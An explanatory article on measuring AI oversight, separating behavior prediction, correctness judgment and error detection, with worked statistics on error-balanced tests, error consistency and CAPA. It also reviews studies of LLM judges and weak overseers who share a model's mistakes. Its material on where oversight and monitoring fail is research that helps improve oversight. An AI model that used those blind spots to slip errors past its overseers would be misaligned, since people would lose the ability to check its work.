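# Predicting what an AI model will do and judging what is correct: how tests of oversight confuse the two

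## Predicting an answer, judging an answer, and spotting an error

Oversight of an AI model means checking what the model does and acting on the result by approving an answer, correcting it, retraining the model, or keeping the model away from work it does badly. The *overseer* is the person or weaker AI model that does the checking, and the *task model* is the model being checked. Researchers test an overseer by asking questions about the task model's answers. They can ask what the task model will answer, what the right answer is, or whether the task model is right. These questions are easy to confuse because an overseer who does well on one will often do well on the others, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the ability the researchers wanted to measure.

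A quiz question might ask whether Rome or New York is further north. The answer is Rome, by a little over one degree of latitude. Many people would guess New York because its winters are colder, and a task model might make the same mistake.

"The model will answer New York" is a *behavior prediction*, a statement of what the task model will output on a given input. A scorer compares it with the model's actual output, regardless of which city is further north. "Rome is further north" is a *correctness judgment*, a statement of what the right answer is. The scorer compares it with the *ground truth*, the answer treated as correct when computing scores, regardless of what the model outputs. An answer key can contain mistakes, but the scorer still uses it. "The model has this one wrong" is *error detection*, a statement of whether the task model's answer is right or wrong. Scoring it requires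 both the output and the ground truth. An overseer can make this statement after reading the model's answer or before the model has produced one.

### How the abilities constrain one another

When a question has two options, any two of these facts determine the third: the model's answer, the correct answer, and whether the model errs. If the model answers New York and Rome is correct, the model errs. If Rome is correct and the model errs, it must answer New York, the only wrong option. If the model answers New York and errs, Rome must be correct. Let 0 stand for Rome and 1 for New York, let *m* be the model's answer and *t* the ground truth, and let *e* be 1 if the model errs and 0 if it does not. Then *e* = *m* + *t* (mod 2), which can be solved for any term.

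If Madrid and Istanbul are added to the list, Rome is still the city furthest north. The model's answer and the correct answer together still determine whether the model errs, and if the model is right, knowing either answer still reveals the other. But an overseer who knows that Rome is correct and that the model will err doesn't know which of the other three cities it will name, and a blind guess succeeds one time in three. Likewise, learning that "New York" is wrong leaves three candidates for the correct answer. With *k* options, an error leaves *k* − 1 possibilities, and with a free-form answer it leaves more than anyone could list. A sensible guess may beat a blind one, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

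An overseer works from beliefs, which may be mistaken. Suppose an overseer knows nothing in particular about the task model and uses its own belief about the two cities for everything. It gives that belief as its correctness judgment. It also predicts that the model will say the same thing, which is the *own-answer strategy*. Once it sees the model's answer, it calls the model wrong whenever that answer differs from its own belief. There are four cases.

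| Task model answers | Overseer believes | Correctness judgment | Behavior prediction | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome (right) | Rome (right) | correct | correct | "right": correct |
| Rome (right) | New York (wrong) | incorrect | incorrect | "wrong": incorrect |
| New York (wrong) | Rome (right) | correct | incorrect | "wrong": correct |
| New York (wrong) | New York (wrong) | incorrect | correct | "right": incorrect |

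The overseer's judgment and prediction are both correct or both wrong when the model is right, but exactly one of them is correct when the model is wrong. When both the overseer and the model choose New York, the overseer predicts correctly despite knowing little about geography or the model, because it makes the same mistake as the model. The overseer's verdicts on the model's answer are correct in the same rows as its correctness judgments, so detecting errors is equivalent to judging correctness when there are two options and the answer is visible. The two can differ when there are four options, because an overseer who believes the answer is Madrid and sees the model say New York will correctly call the model wrong even though Madrid is also wrong.

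When a model answers a question correctly, a correct prediction of its answer is also a correct judgment of the question, but when the model is wrong, no answer can be both. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 geography questions right. An overseer who knows geography perfectly but has never seen the model will predict 95 of its answers. An overseer who knows no geography but practices *deference*, accepting the model's answer without checking it, will also answer 95 questions correctly. Only the five questions the model gets wrong could show that the first overseer doesn't know the model and the second doesn't know geography.

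### The false-belief test

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1970s while studying apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether a chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She may have worked out what the actor wanted and knew, or she may have put herself in his place and picked what she would do there, without inferring anything about his knowledge. Premack and Woodruff called the second possibility empathy, and it is close to the own-answer strategy. They proposed to separate the two explanations by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices stayed the same whoever was in the cage, that would favor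 empathy.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett commented on their paper in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), and psychologists took his argument as a design for an experiment. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) restates the argument compactly. Correctly predicting what individual B will do is not enough to show that individual A can reason about B's mental states, because A can often make the prediction by looking at the world. If A knows that there is chocolate in the basket and sees B hunting for food, A may expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what B believes. A sounder test uses a case in which B's belief is false. The state of the world then points to one action and B's belief to another, so a correct prediction suggests that A understands that belief drives behavior.

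Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into an experiment for children. According to their 1983 abstract, reproduced in *Theory of Mind* on PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, children aged three to nine watched two sketches. In each, a character put an object in one place and left, and the object was moved while he was away. The children then had to indicate where he would look for it when he returned. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because when the four- to six-year-olds erred, they had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

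The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind* describes younger children as consistently naming the place where the object really is, and children in general as going from consistently wrong to consistently correct. A child who guessed between two places would be right half the time. One would expect consistent error from a child who bases predictions on where the object really is, and the same child would seem excellent at predicting anyone whose beliefs were true.

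For an overseer, the task model's answer corresponds to the character's belief, and the ground truth corresponds to the object's real location. The analogy is good but imperfect, because the child watches the object move and so knows where it is, while an overseer may be mistaken about the truth. Researchers therefore need to distinguish the model's disagreements with the overseer from its errors. The own-answer strategy fails whenever the model's answer differs from the overseer's belief, even if the model is right. For example, someone who thinks New York is further north than Rome, but predicts that the model will say Rome, has shown some knowledge of the model. Deference fails only when the model's answer differs from the truth. Researchers can find the model's errors using the answer key, but they have to ask each overseer what they believe.

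A child can also pass the false-belief test without representing anyone's belief. The psychologist William Fabricius holds that children between about four and six assume, as a rule of thumb, that someone who has not seen everything that happened will act unsuccessfully. In a task with two boxes, the child can then name the only wrong box. This is the same elimination step as in the two-city question, and it would not work with a third box because there would be two wrong boxes to choose from.

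Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, reject this account of what children are doing but accept its implication for a story that includes one character with a true belief and one with a false belief. A child who predicts from reality will be right only about the character with the true belief, while a child who follows Fabricius's rule will be right only about the other, provided that neither character has watched the whole sequence of events. Either child would therefore get half the answers right. In the condition of their experiment with such a story, children did well on both kinds of question. Among those who had passed a separate false-belief screening, every age group answered at least 75% of the true-belief questions correctly. This is fairly strong evidence against Fabricius's rule as a full explanation, though Rakoczy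 and Schidelko concede that the analysis was formally exploratory and that some children may have the concept of belief and still sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

An oversight test made up only of the model's errors would also have a loophole. If each question had two options, an overseer could predict every answer from subject knowledge alone by assuming that the model is always wrong. The test therefore also needs questions that the model answers correctly. This is one reason to include equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, as Hase and Bansal (2020) did in *Evaluating Explainable AI* when they measured how well people predict a model's behavior.

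Research on children suggests caution in interpreting an overseer's failure on such a test. Bloom and German argue that success on a false-belief task is informative about a child's concepts, but failure may not be. The child has to follow two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally (the character in the best-known version) *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve beliefs, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. They may have trouble setting aside what they know to be true. According to the show notes for *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an interview with Dennett on the podcast Neurodiving, he thought such tests should look for spontaneous behavior, like laughter at a puppet show, because answers to verbal questions are too hard to interpret.

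An overseer can make the same mistake. When told to predict the model's answer, it may start solving the quiz question instead. A low score on questions the model gets wrong would then reflect that mistake as much as any ignorance about the model.

Other mental states besides false belief are also worth tracking. Phillips and Norby object that it is a mistake to equate the usual test, which covers one special case, with the general capacity to represent how someone else understands the world, even when that understanding differs from one's own. Bloom and German cite a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, in which two-year-olds who wanted help reaching a toy were more likely to name it and gesture toward it if their parent had been out of the room when it was put on the shelf. These children were tracking what the parent did not know, rather than a false belief. An overseer might likewise know that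 a model has never had access to some document without being able to predict what the model will make up instead.

### What each ability is good for

The distinction matters in practice because overseers have different jobs to do, and the jobs call for different knowledge.

A hospital deciding whether to let a model suggest drug doses should first try to predict how the model will fail on new patients. This behavior prediction has to be fairly specific, because a dose slightly too low and a dose ten times too high are both wrong, but only the second is likely to kill. The person making the prediction also needs some medical knowledge to recognize that the predicted dose is wrong.

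Correcting a bad dose is different because the pharmacist needs to know the right dose, and could know everything about the model's habits without being any closer to it. Detecting the error helps, but it identifies the right answer only when there is a single alternative, and even then the overseer has to make the inference. In *Epistemology for Beginners* (Mascaro and Morin, 2015), two-year-olds believed that a coin was hidden in one of two boxes. When the experimenter told them that the coin was not in a certain box, 11 of 13 chose the other one. When a puppet named a box and the experimenter then said that this was not true, 10 of the same 13 still chose the box the puppet had named. Mascaro and Morin suspect that young children have the concept of falsity early but often fail to use it because they are trusting.

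A person may be able to decide when to rely on a model without predicting its exact answer or knowing the right one. A nurse who has noticed that the model does badly with patients on dialysis can refuse its advice for those patients and send the question to a specialist. She only needs to judge reasonably well whether the model is likely to be right, and she can do that from its track record.

These differences matter more as the model becomes more capable than its overseer. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable model. Such an overseer starts with too little subject knowledge, so correctness judgment is the ability it is least likely to have. Researchers study ways to compensate for this, including sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and debate, in which two models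 argue for opposing answers before a judge. A non-expert who reaches mostly right answers in such an experiment may have learned to check the model's work, or may have deferred to a model that was mostly right.

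## How task knowledge alone can produce correct predictions

If a model answers 95 out of 100 geography questions correctly, an overseer who knows every answer can correctly predict 95 of the model's answers by giving their own. Real overseers make mistakes too, but a wrong answer is sometimes still a correct prediction because the model has made the same mistake. A short formula gives the expected score for this strategy.

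Let *a* be the task model's accuracy, *h* the predictor's own accuracy, and *k* the number of options. A prediction succeeds whenever the two answers match. They match if both are right, which has probability *ah* as long as the predictor's errors are independent of the model's. They can also match if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), but then the predictor must have picked the same wrong option as the model. If errors spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong options, this happens one time in *k* − 1. The expected score is therefore:

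*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)/(*k* − 1)

On a two-option test where the model and the predictor are each right 95% of the time, this comes to 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. If each is right 90% of the time, it comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Almost all of the score comes from questions both get right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which compares 45 vision models with people, also gives the 0.905 figure, as a warning that raw agreement between two accurate answerers mostly reflects their accuracy.

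### What balancing removes

To correct for this, Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong model answers. In this *error-balanced test set*, *a* is 0.5. With two options, the formula becomes 0.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*), which equals 0.5 for any *h*. An expert's task knowledge improves their predictions on questions the model gets right and worsens them by the same amount on questions it gets wrong.

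With four options, the gains and losses from expertise no longer cancel. A guesser matches the model's answer on a quarter of the questions, both in the half the model gets right and in the half it gets wrong. An expert matches it on every question in the first half and on none in the second. Expertise therefore raises the match rate by 75 percentage points in the first half and lowers it by only 25 in the second, so the expert's overall match rate is 0.5 and the guesser's is 0.25.

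| Model accuracy | Predictor accuracy | Score with two options | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.813 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | guessing | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Each extra point of predictor accuracy changes the score by (*ak* − 1)/(*k* − 1) points, which is zero only when *a* = 1/*k*. To cancel the advantage of subject knowledge on a four-option test, researchers would need three wrong model answers for every right one. Every predictor who relies on the own-answer strategy would then score 0.25, as would an expert who deliberately named wrong options. These results assume that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, but real errors are usually neither.

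### When both find the same questions hard

Suppose a two-option test has 80 easy questions and 40 hard ones. The model and the predictor both get all the easy questions right and guess on the hard ones. Each gets 20 of the hard questions right on average. Of the 40 hard questions, they are on average both right on 10, both wrong on 10, and disagree on the other 20.

The model has now answered 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly. The predictor is right on 90 of the first group (80 easy and 10 hard) and 10 of the second. Researchers build an error-balanced set from the 20 errors and a random 20 of the correct answers. The predictor still gives its own answers, which match the model's on about 18 of the correct answers and 10 of the errors. It therefore scores about 28 out of 40, or 0.70, without knowing anything about the model.

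In general, if the predictor correctly answers a share *c* of the questions the model gets right and a share *d* of those it gets wrong, the score on a balanced two-option set is 0.5 + (*c* − *d*)/2. Here *c* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5. Balancing fails because all the model's errors come from hard questions, while four in five of its correct answers come from easy ones. If the researchers took the 20 correct answers only from hard questions, the score would fall to 0.5, but they would need a measure of difficulty that holds for both the model and the predictor.

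In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives the general rule for how often such programs fail together. It defines the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of difficulty. Independently written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In the 120-question example, each answerer errs on 1/6 of the questions, so independence would give joint errors on 1/36 of them. The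 variance of difficulty adds 2/36, which brings the total to 1/12, or the 10 questions that both got wrong.

The theorem covers programs from a single population of programmers, but a person and a language model may not find the same things hard. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings for 2,000 competition mathematics questions and the average accuracy of 35 models. But in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short student answers, language models were not reliably worse at grading the items on which human graders disagreed. Disagreement among graders is a rough stand-in for difficulty, since a vague marking scheme can also cause it. Still, a researcher can't assume that questions that are equally hard for people will be equally hard for the model.

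### Measuring shared errors

*Error consistency* measures how far two answerers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong options. Expected agreement is *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), the rate at which the two would agree if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means both are wrong on exactly the same questions.

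On the full 120-question test, the model and the predictor agree on 100 questions, or 0.833. Each is right 5/6 of the time, so expected agreement is 0.722 if their errors are independent. Error consistency is therefore (0.833 − 0.722)/(1 − 0.722) = 0.40. On the balanced set, it is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), also 0.40. Balancing lowered the predictor's score but did not change error consistency.

The measure is a rescaled covariance. Each of the two answerers has a column with a 1 for every question it gets right and a 0 for every question it gets wrong. Athreya and Malladi show that observed agreement exceeds expected agreement by exactly twice the covariance of the two columns. In the example, the covariance is 0.0556, and doubling it gives the 0.111 in the numerator. An answerer's accuracy determines the average of its column, but not whether its zeros fall in the same rows as the other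 answerer's.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the number a more intuitive meaning. Imagine that one answerer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and performs independently on the rest. If the answerer being copied is right on exactly half of the items, error consistency equals the copied share, whatever the copier's accuracy. An error-balanced set meets this condition, with the task model as the one being copied. Without balance the number can mislead. Take the same predictor, right on 90% of the model's correct answers and 50% of its errors, and let the model be right 90% of the time. Error consistency drops to 0.34, although the copied share is still 0.40. (Nobody has to copy anything for this to happen, since shared difficulty produces the same pattern.)

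An expert who never errs has an error consistency of 0 with any imperfect model, no matter how many of the model's answers the expert predicts correctly. So a high score with low error consistency between the model and the predictor's own answers suggests plain subject knowledge. High error consistency is a sign that balancing will not remove the advantage of the own-answer strategy. However, the measure is noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, a 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, which corresponds to about ten percentage points of the predictor's score on a balanced two-option test.

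How much a model's errors overlap with people's depends on the model. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers of the time shared more errors with one another than people did, while the overlap between classifiers and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures with misleading textures. Athreya and Malladi used silhouettes of objects, on which the average pair of human observers had an error consistency of 0.489. Four of their 45 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded that figure. But of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 fell below 0.489. A person's own answers may therefore predict one model's errors fairly well and an equally accurate model's errors badly, so researchers have to measure the overlap for each pair.

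### Sharing the same wrong answer

With more than two options, when the predictor and the task model are both wrong, the predictor gets credit only if it chose the same wrong option. The formula puts this chance at one in *k* − 1, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. So when researchers use one language model to predict another, the predictor may reproduce the task model's errors without modelling it at all.

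Human predictors get less help of this kind. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, had real students' answers to 3,202 four-option questions. When a language model erred, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 50 to 59% of the time. This is close to the figure for pairs of models, but a model matches an individual student's error less often, because students often pick one of the less common wrong answers. In an example the paper uses to explain its scoring, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. One small model picked the most common, second and third wrong options in 54%, 31% and 15% of its errors. On the example question, such a model would match a randomly chosen mistaken student 38% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

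Error consistency misses all of this because it treats any two errors as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA keeps the form of error consistency but calculates both observed and expected agreement differently. Its expected agreement uses the own-answer formula from the start of this section, with each model's accuracy replaced by the average probability it gives to the correct option. CAPA is therefore zero when the own-answer strategy would do exactly as well as the formula predicts.

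Suppose the model answers half the questions on a four-option test correctly, the predictor answers 70% correctly, and whether one errs on a question is independent of whether the other does. Error consistency is then 0. If the two choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err, the predictor's score is 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.44, while the formula gives 0.40. CAPA counts the extra matches, so its value is 0.04/0.60, or about 0.07.

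CAPA also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. If one model puts 49% on Rome and 51% on New York, and another puts 51% on Rome and 49% on New York, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA's observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn at random from the two distributions would match, which here is just under one half.

### AI judges that share the model's mistakes

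A language model that grades another model's answers without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

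Goel and colleagues looked for the same effect in free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions, using nine judges and 39 graded models. They used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for every judge. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

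When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They call these results correlations because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

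Shared difficulty may not be the main reason models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On the main dataset, a majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of human disagreement, which accounted for only 6.8% of this gap. Part of the rest seems to come from a shared bias. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the mistakes were calling two sentences contradictory when they were not.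 Human disagreement may miss what makes an item hard for a language model, but a test that controls for difficulty to humans could still leave most of the shared errors in place.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Error consistency, CAPA and error-balanced test sets depend on knowing which answers are right, at least on a sample of questions. An overseer of a deployed model often doesn't have this information. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) worked out how much shared error one can prove without it.

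*False agreement* occurs when two models both accept a false claim. Its rate is the product of the two models' error rates on false claims, plus a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. If the first model makes all the errors the second makes, both will accept 5%.

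Gorbett and colleagues prove that models share some errors by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody checks which. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and the rate of false agreement cannot be lower. In their example, two models see 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without checking the answers.

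More statistics on the models' verdicts can't raise the floor without assumptions about which claims are true. Suppose both models accept the first claim of a pair and reject the second. Both are right if the first claim is true and wrong if it is false, but their verdicts are the same either way. The only guaranteed upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

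Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. The models tended to say yes too often, which inflates both false agreement and the floor, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for a yes. After this adjustment, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on three datasets, which covered reading questions, sentence inference and film reviews. The provable floor was only 2% to 11%. On simple factual statements, the share of false claims was below 3%.

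Another test used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its output. With one kind of probe, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate than the outputs. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. The probes also contradicted themselves less often, so the floor captured a smaller fraction of their shared errors.

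Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With the same kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement did not fall. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that some claims are hard for every model, though they did not test this directly. Even if errors were uncorrelated, two models that each make many mistakes would sometimes make the same one.

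## Test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong model answers

Hase and Bansal designed their error-balanced test to find out whether explanations of a model help people predict it. They measured *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts what the model will output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output on it, then predicts the output on a changed version of the input. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed both tasks in 2017.

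Other researchers had already run forward simulation tests, but Hase and Bansal thought those tests left too much uncontrolled. In three of them, participants made predictions about the same items whose explanations they had seen, which can make the task trivial because some explanations contain the answer. None of the earlier tests had a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. A 2018 test by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues did not include equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so participants could succeed by guessing the true label. Participants could also decline to predict, which favors explanations that are reliable but cover very few inputs.

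### The 2020 experiment

Hase and Bansal used two datasets. One contained 10,662 excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as favorable or unfavorable. The other contained records of 15,682 people, and a second network predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right on 80.93% of the reviews and 83.49% of the income records.

There were five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior around one input and lists the words or features with the most weight. Anchor finds a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network nearly always gives the same output. The Decision Boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes. The Prototype method uses a different network, which classifies an input by its most similar learned example and shows that example as the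 explanation. The Composite method combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with a new dataset and method. After a few exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 predictions remained.

The forward test had four phases. Each student studied 16 examples that showed the input, the correct label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations. No group repeated the phases without explanations, so practice could also have helped. Its effect was probably small, because several of the measured changes were close to zero or negative.

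The test sets contained equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In the film task, a false positive is an unfavorable review that the model called favorable. Someone predicting the model's answers would therefore score 50% by always answering "favorable" or by always giving the true label.

In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its correct label and the model's output, and predicted the model's output on an edited version of the input. They made one prediction without an explanation of the original output and one with it. The edit flipped the model's output in half of the cases, so predicting "no change" every time would also score 50%. If the edits didn't change the correct labels, the model would also be right on half of the edited inputs. But the edits replaced words with similar ones at random, and nobody labelled the edited inputs.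 When an edit changed what a review meant, a student could still have done well by giving their own opinion of the new sentence.

### What the explanations changed

The first row of this table gives the students' average accuracy before they saw explanations. The other rows give the change afterwards, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures group the same responses differently from the last two.

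| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant: LIME's gain of 11.25 points on income records (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20) and Prototype's gain of 9.53 points in counterfactual tests (about 1 to 18). Even if no explanation had any effect, about one in twenty comparisons would be significant by chance, so this is fairly weak evidence that either method works. It is also weak evidence that the other methods don't work, because the confidence intervals are wide enough to include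 useful effects.

The students did better than 50% before they saw any explanations. They may have learned something about the model from the 16 examples. The questions that were hard for the model may also have been hard for them. In the 120-question example, this overlap was enough for a predictor who knew nothing about the model to score 70%. Hase and Bansal did not collect the students' own answers to the questions, which would have helped to distinguish these two possible causes.

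One item shows how an explanation can help a student predict the model's output. The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as favorable, and an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers". A student going by their own reading would probably call both versions unfavorable. LIME showed that the model gave "funny" and "moment" much more weight than "sucks". The edit kept both of those words, which suggested that the output would stay favorable, and it did. With LIME or Prototype explanations, 5 of 6 responses were correct, compared with 3 of 6 before. Anchor was less helpful on another review, where its rule depended on "bittersweet", a word the edit had removed.

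Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted success. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On income records, students gave Prototype the lowest average rating of the five methods, though it was the one that helped in counterfactual tests.

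Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported similar results from a larger experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial curves, using heatmaps that highlighted the part of the curve behind each decision. For some groups, they shifted the highlighting away from that part. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43). The group with the least accurate heatmaps predicted 52.5% of the decisions correctly, where guessing would give 50%, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

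### From a balanced score to ordinary use

A model that is wrong half the time on a test may be wrong only a tenth of the time in use, so a balanced score doesn't say how often an overseer will be right in practice. Researchers can estimate this by keeping separate scores for the two halves of the test and weighting them by the model's real accuracy *a*:

expected score in use = *a* × (score when the model is right) + (1 − *a*) × (score when the model is wrong)

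The same formula works for behavior prediction and error detection. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a small pilot study of error detection in which 33 people saw explanations of how models had classified photographs of birds. They judged whether each prediction was right without seeing the predicted species. With Grad-CAM, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction, they accepted 72% of right predictions and rejected 57% of wrong ones, an average of 64.6%. With PDiscoFormer, which divides the bird into parts and shows the evidence from each, they accepted 78% of right predictions but rejected only 24% of wrong ones. The average was 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

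Suppose both models are right 90% of the time in ordinary use. The Grad-CAM group's expected score is then 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 57%, or 70.5%, and the PDiscoFormer group's is 72.2%. The PDiscoFormer group could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones, but it now scores higher because it accepted more of both. Someone who accepted every prediction without looking would score 90%. The reweighted score is the right one for estimating how many bad decisions will get through, but it's a poor measure of whether people can detect errors.

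*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used this kind of weighting in a study where 320 people judged whether an image classifier's labels were right. The researchers chose 50 right and 50 wrong labels at each of three levels of difficulty, then weighted the scores for the six groups by how common each kind of image was. On ImageNet, which includes many everyday objects, people who saw the label and the classifier's confidence score had a weighted accuracy of 84.8%. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence reached 80.8%.

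Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If a balanced test has 40 items and the model is right 90% of the time in use, the 20 items it answered correctly get nine-tenths of the weight in the reweighted score. A random sample of 40 answers would give a more precise estimate for ordinary use, but it would contain about four errors, which is too few to learn much about what people do when the model is wrong.

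### When participants know the error rate

People who know that half of a model's answers are wrong will probably trust it less than people who expect it to be right nine times out of ten. Hase and Bansal's screening test checked that students understood the balancing, so at least they all started with the same expectation. Keeping the rate secret also causes a problem, because participants who get feedback will start to work it out, some faster than others.

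Knowing the error rate can also raise scores. The balanced set in the 120-question example contained 20 errors, all on hard questions, and 20 right answers, about 16 of them on easy questions. An expert who has never seen the model but knows that half of the answers in the set are wrong could guess that the errors are on the hard questions. The expert would then predict the right answer to every easy question and the wrong answer to every hard one, matching the model on about 36 of the 40 items, a score of 0.90.

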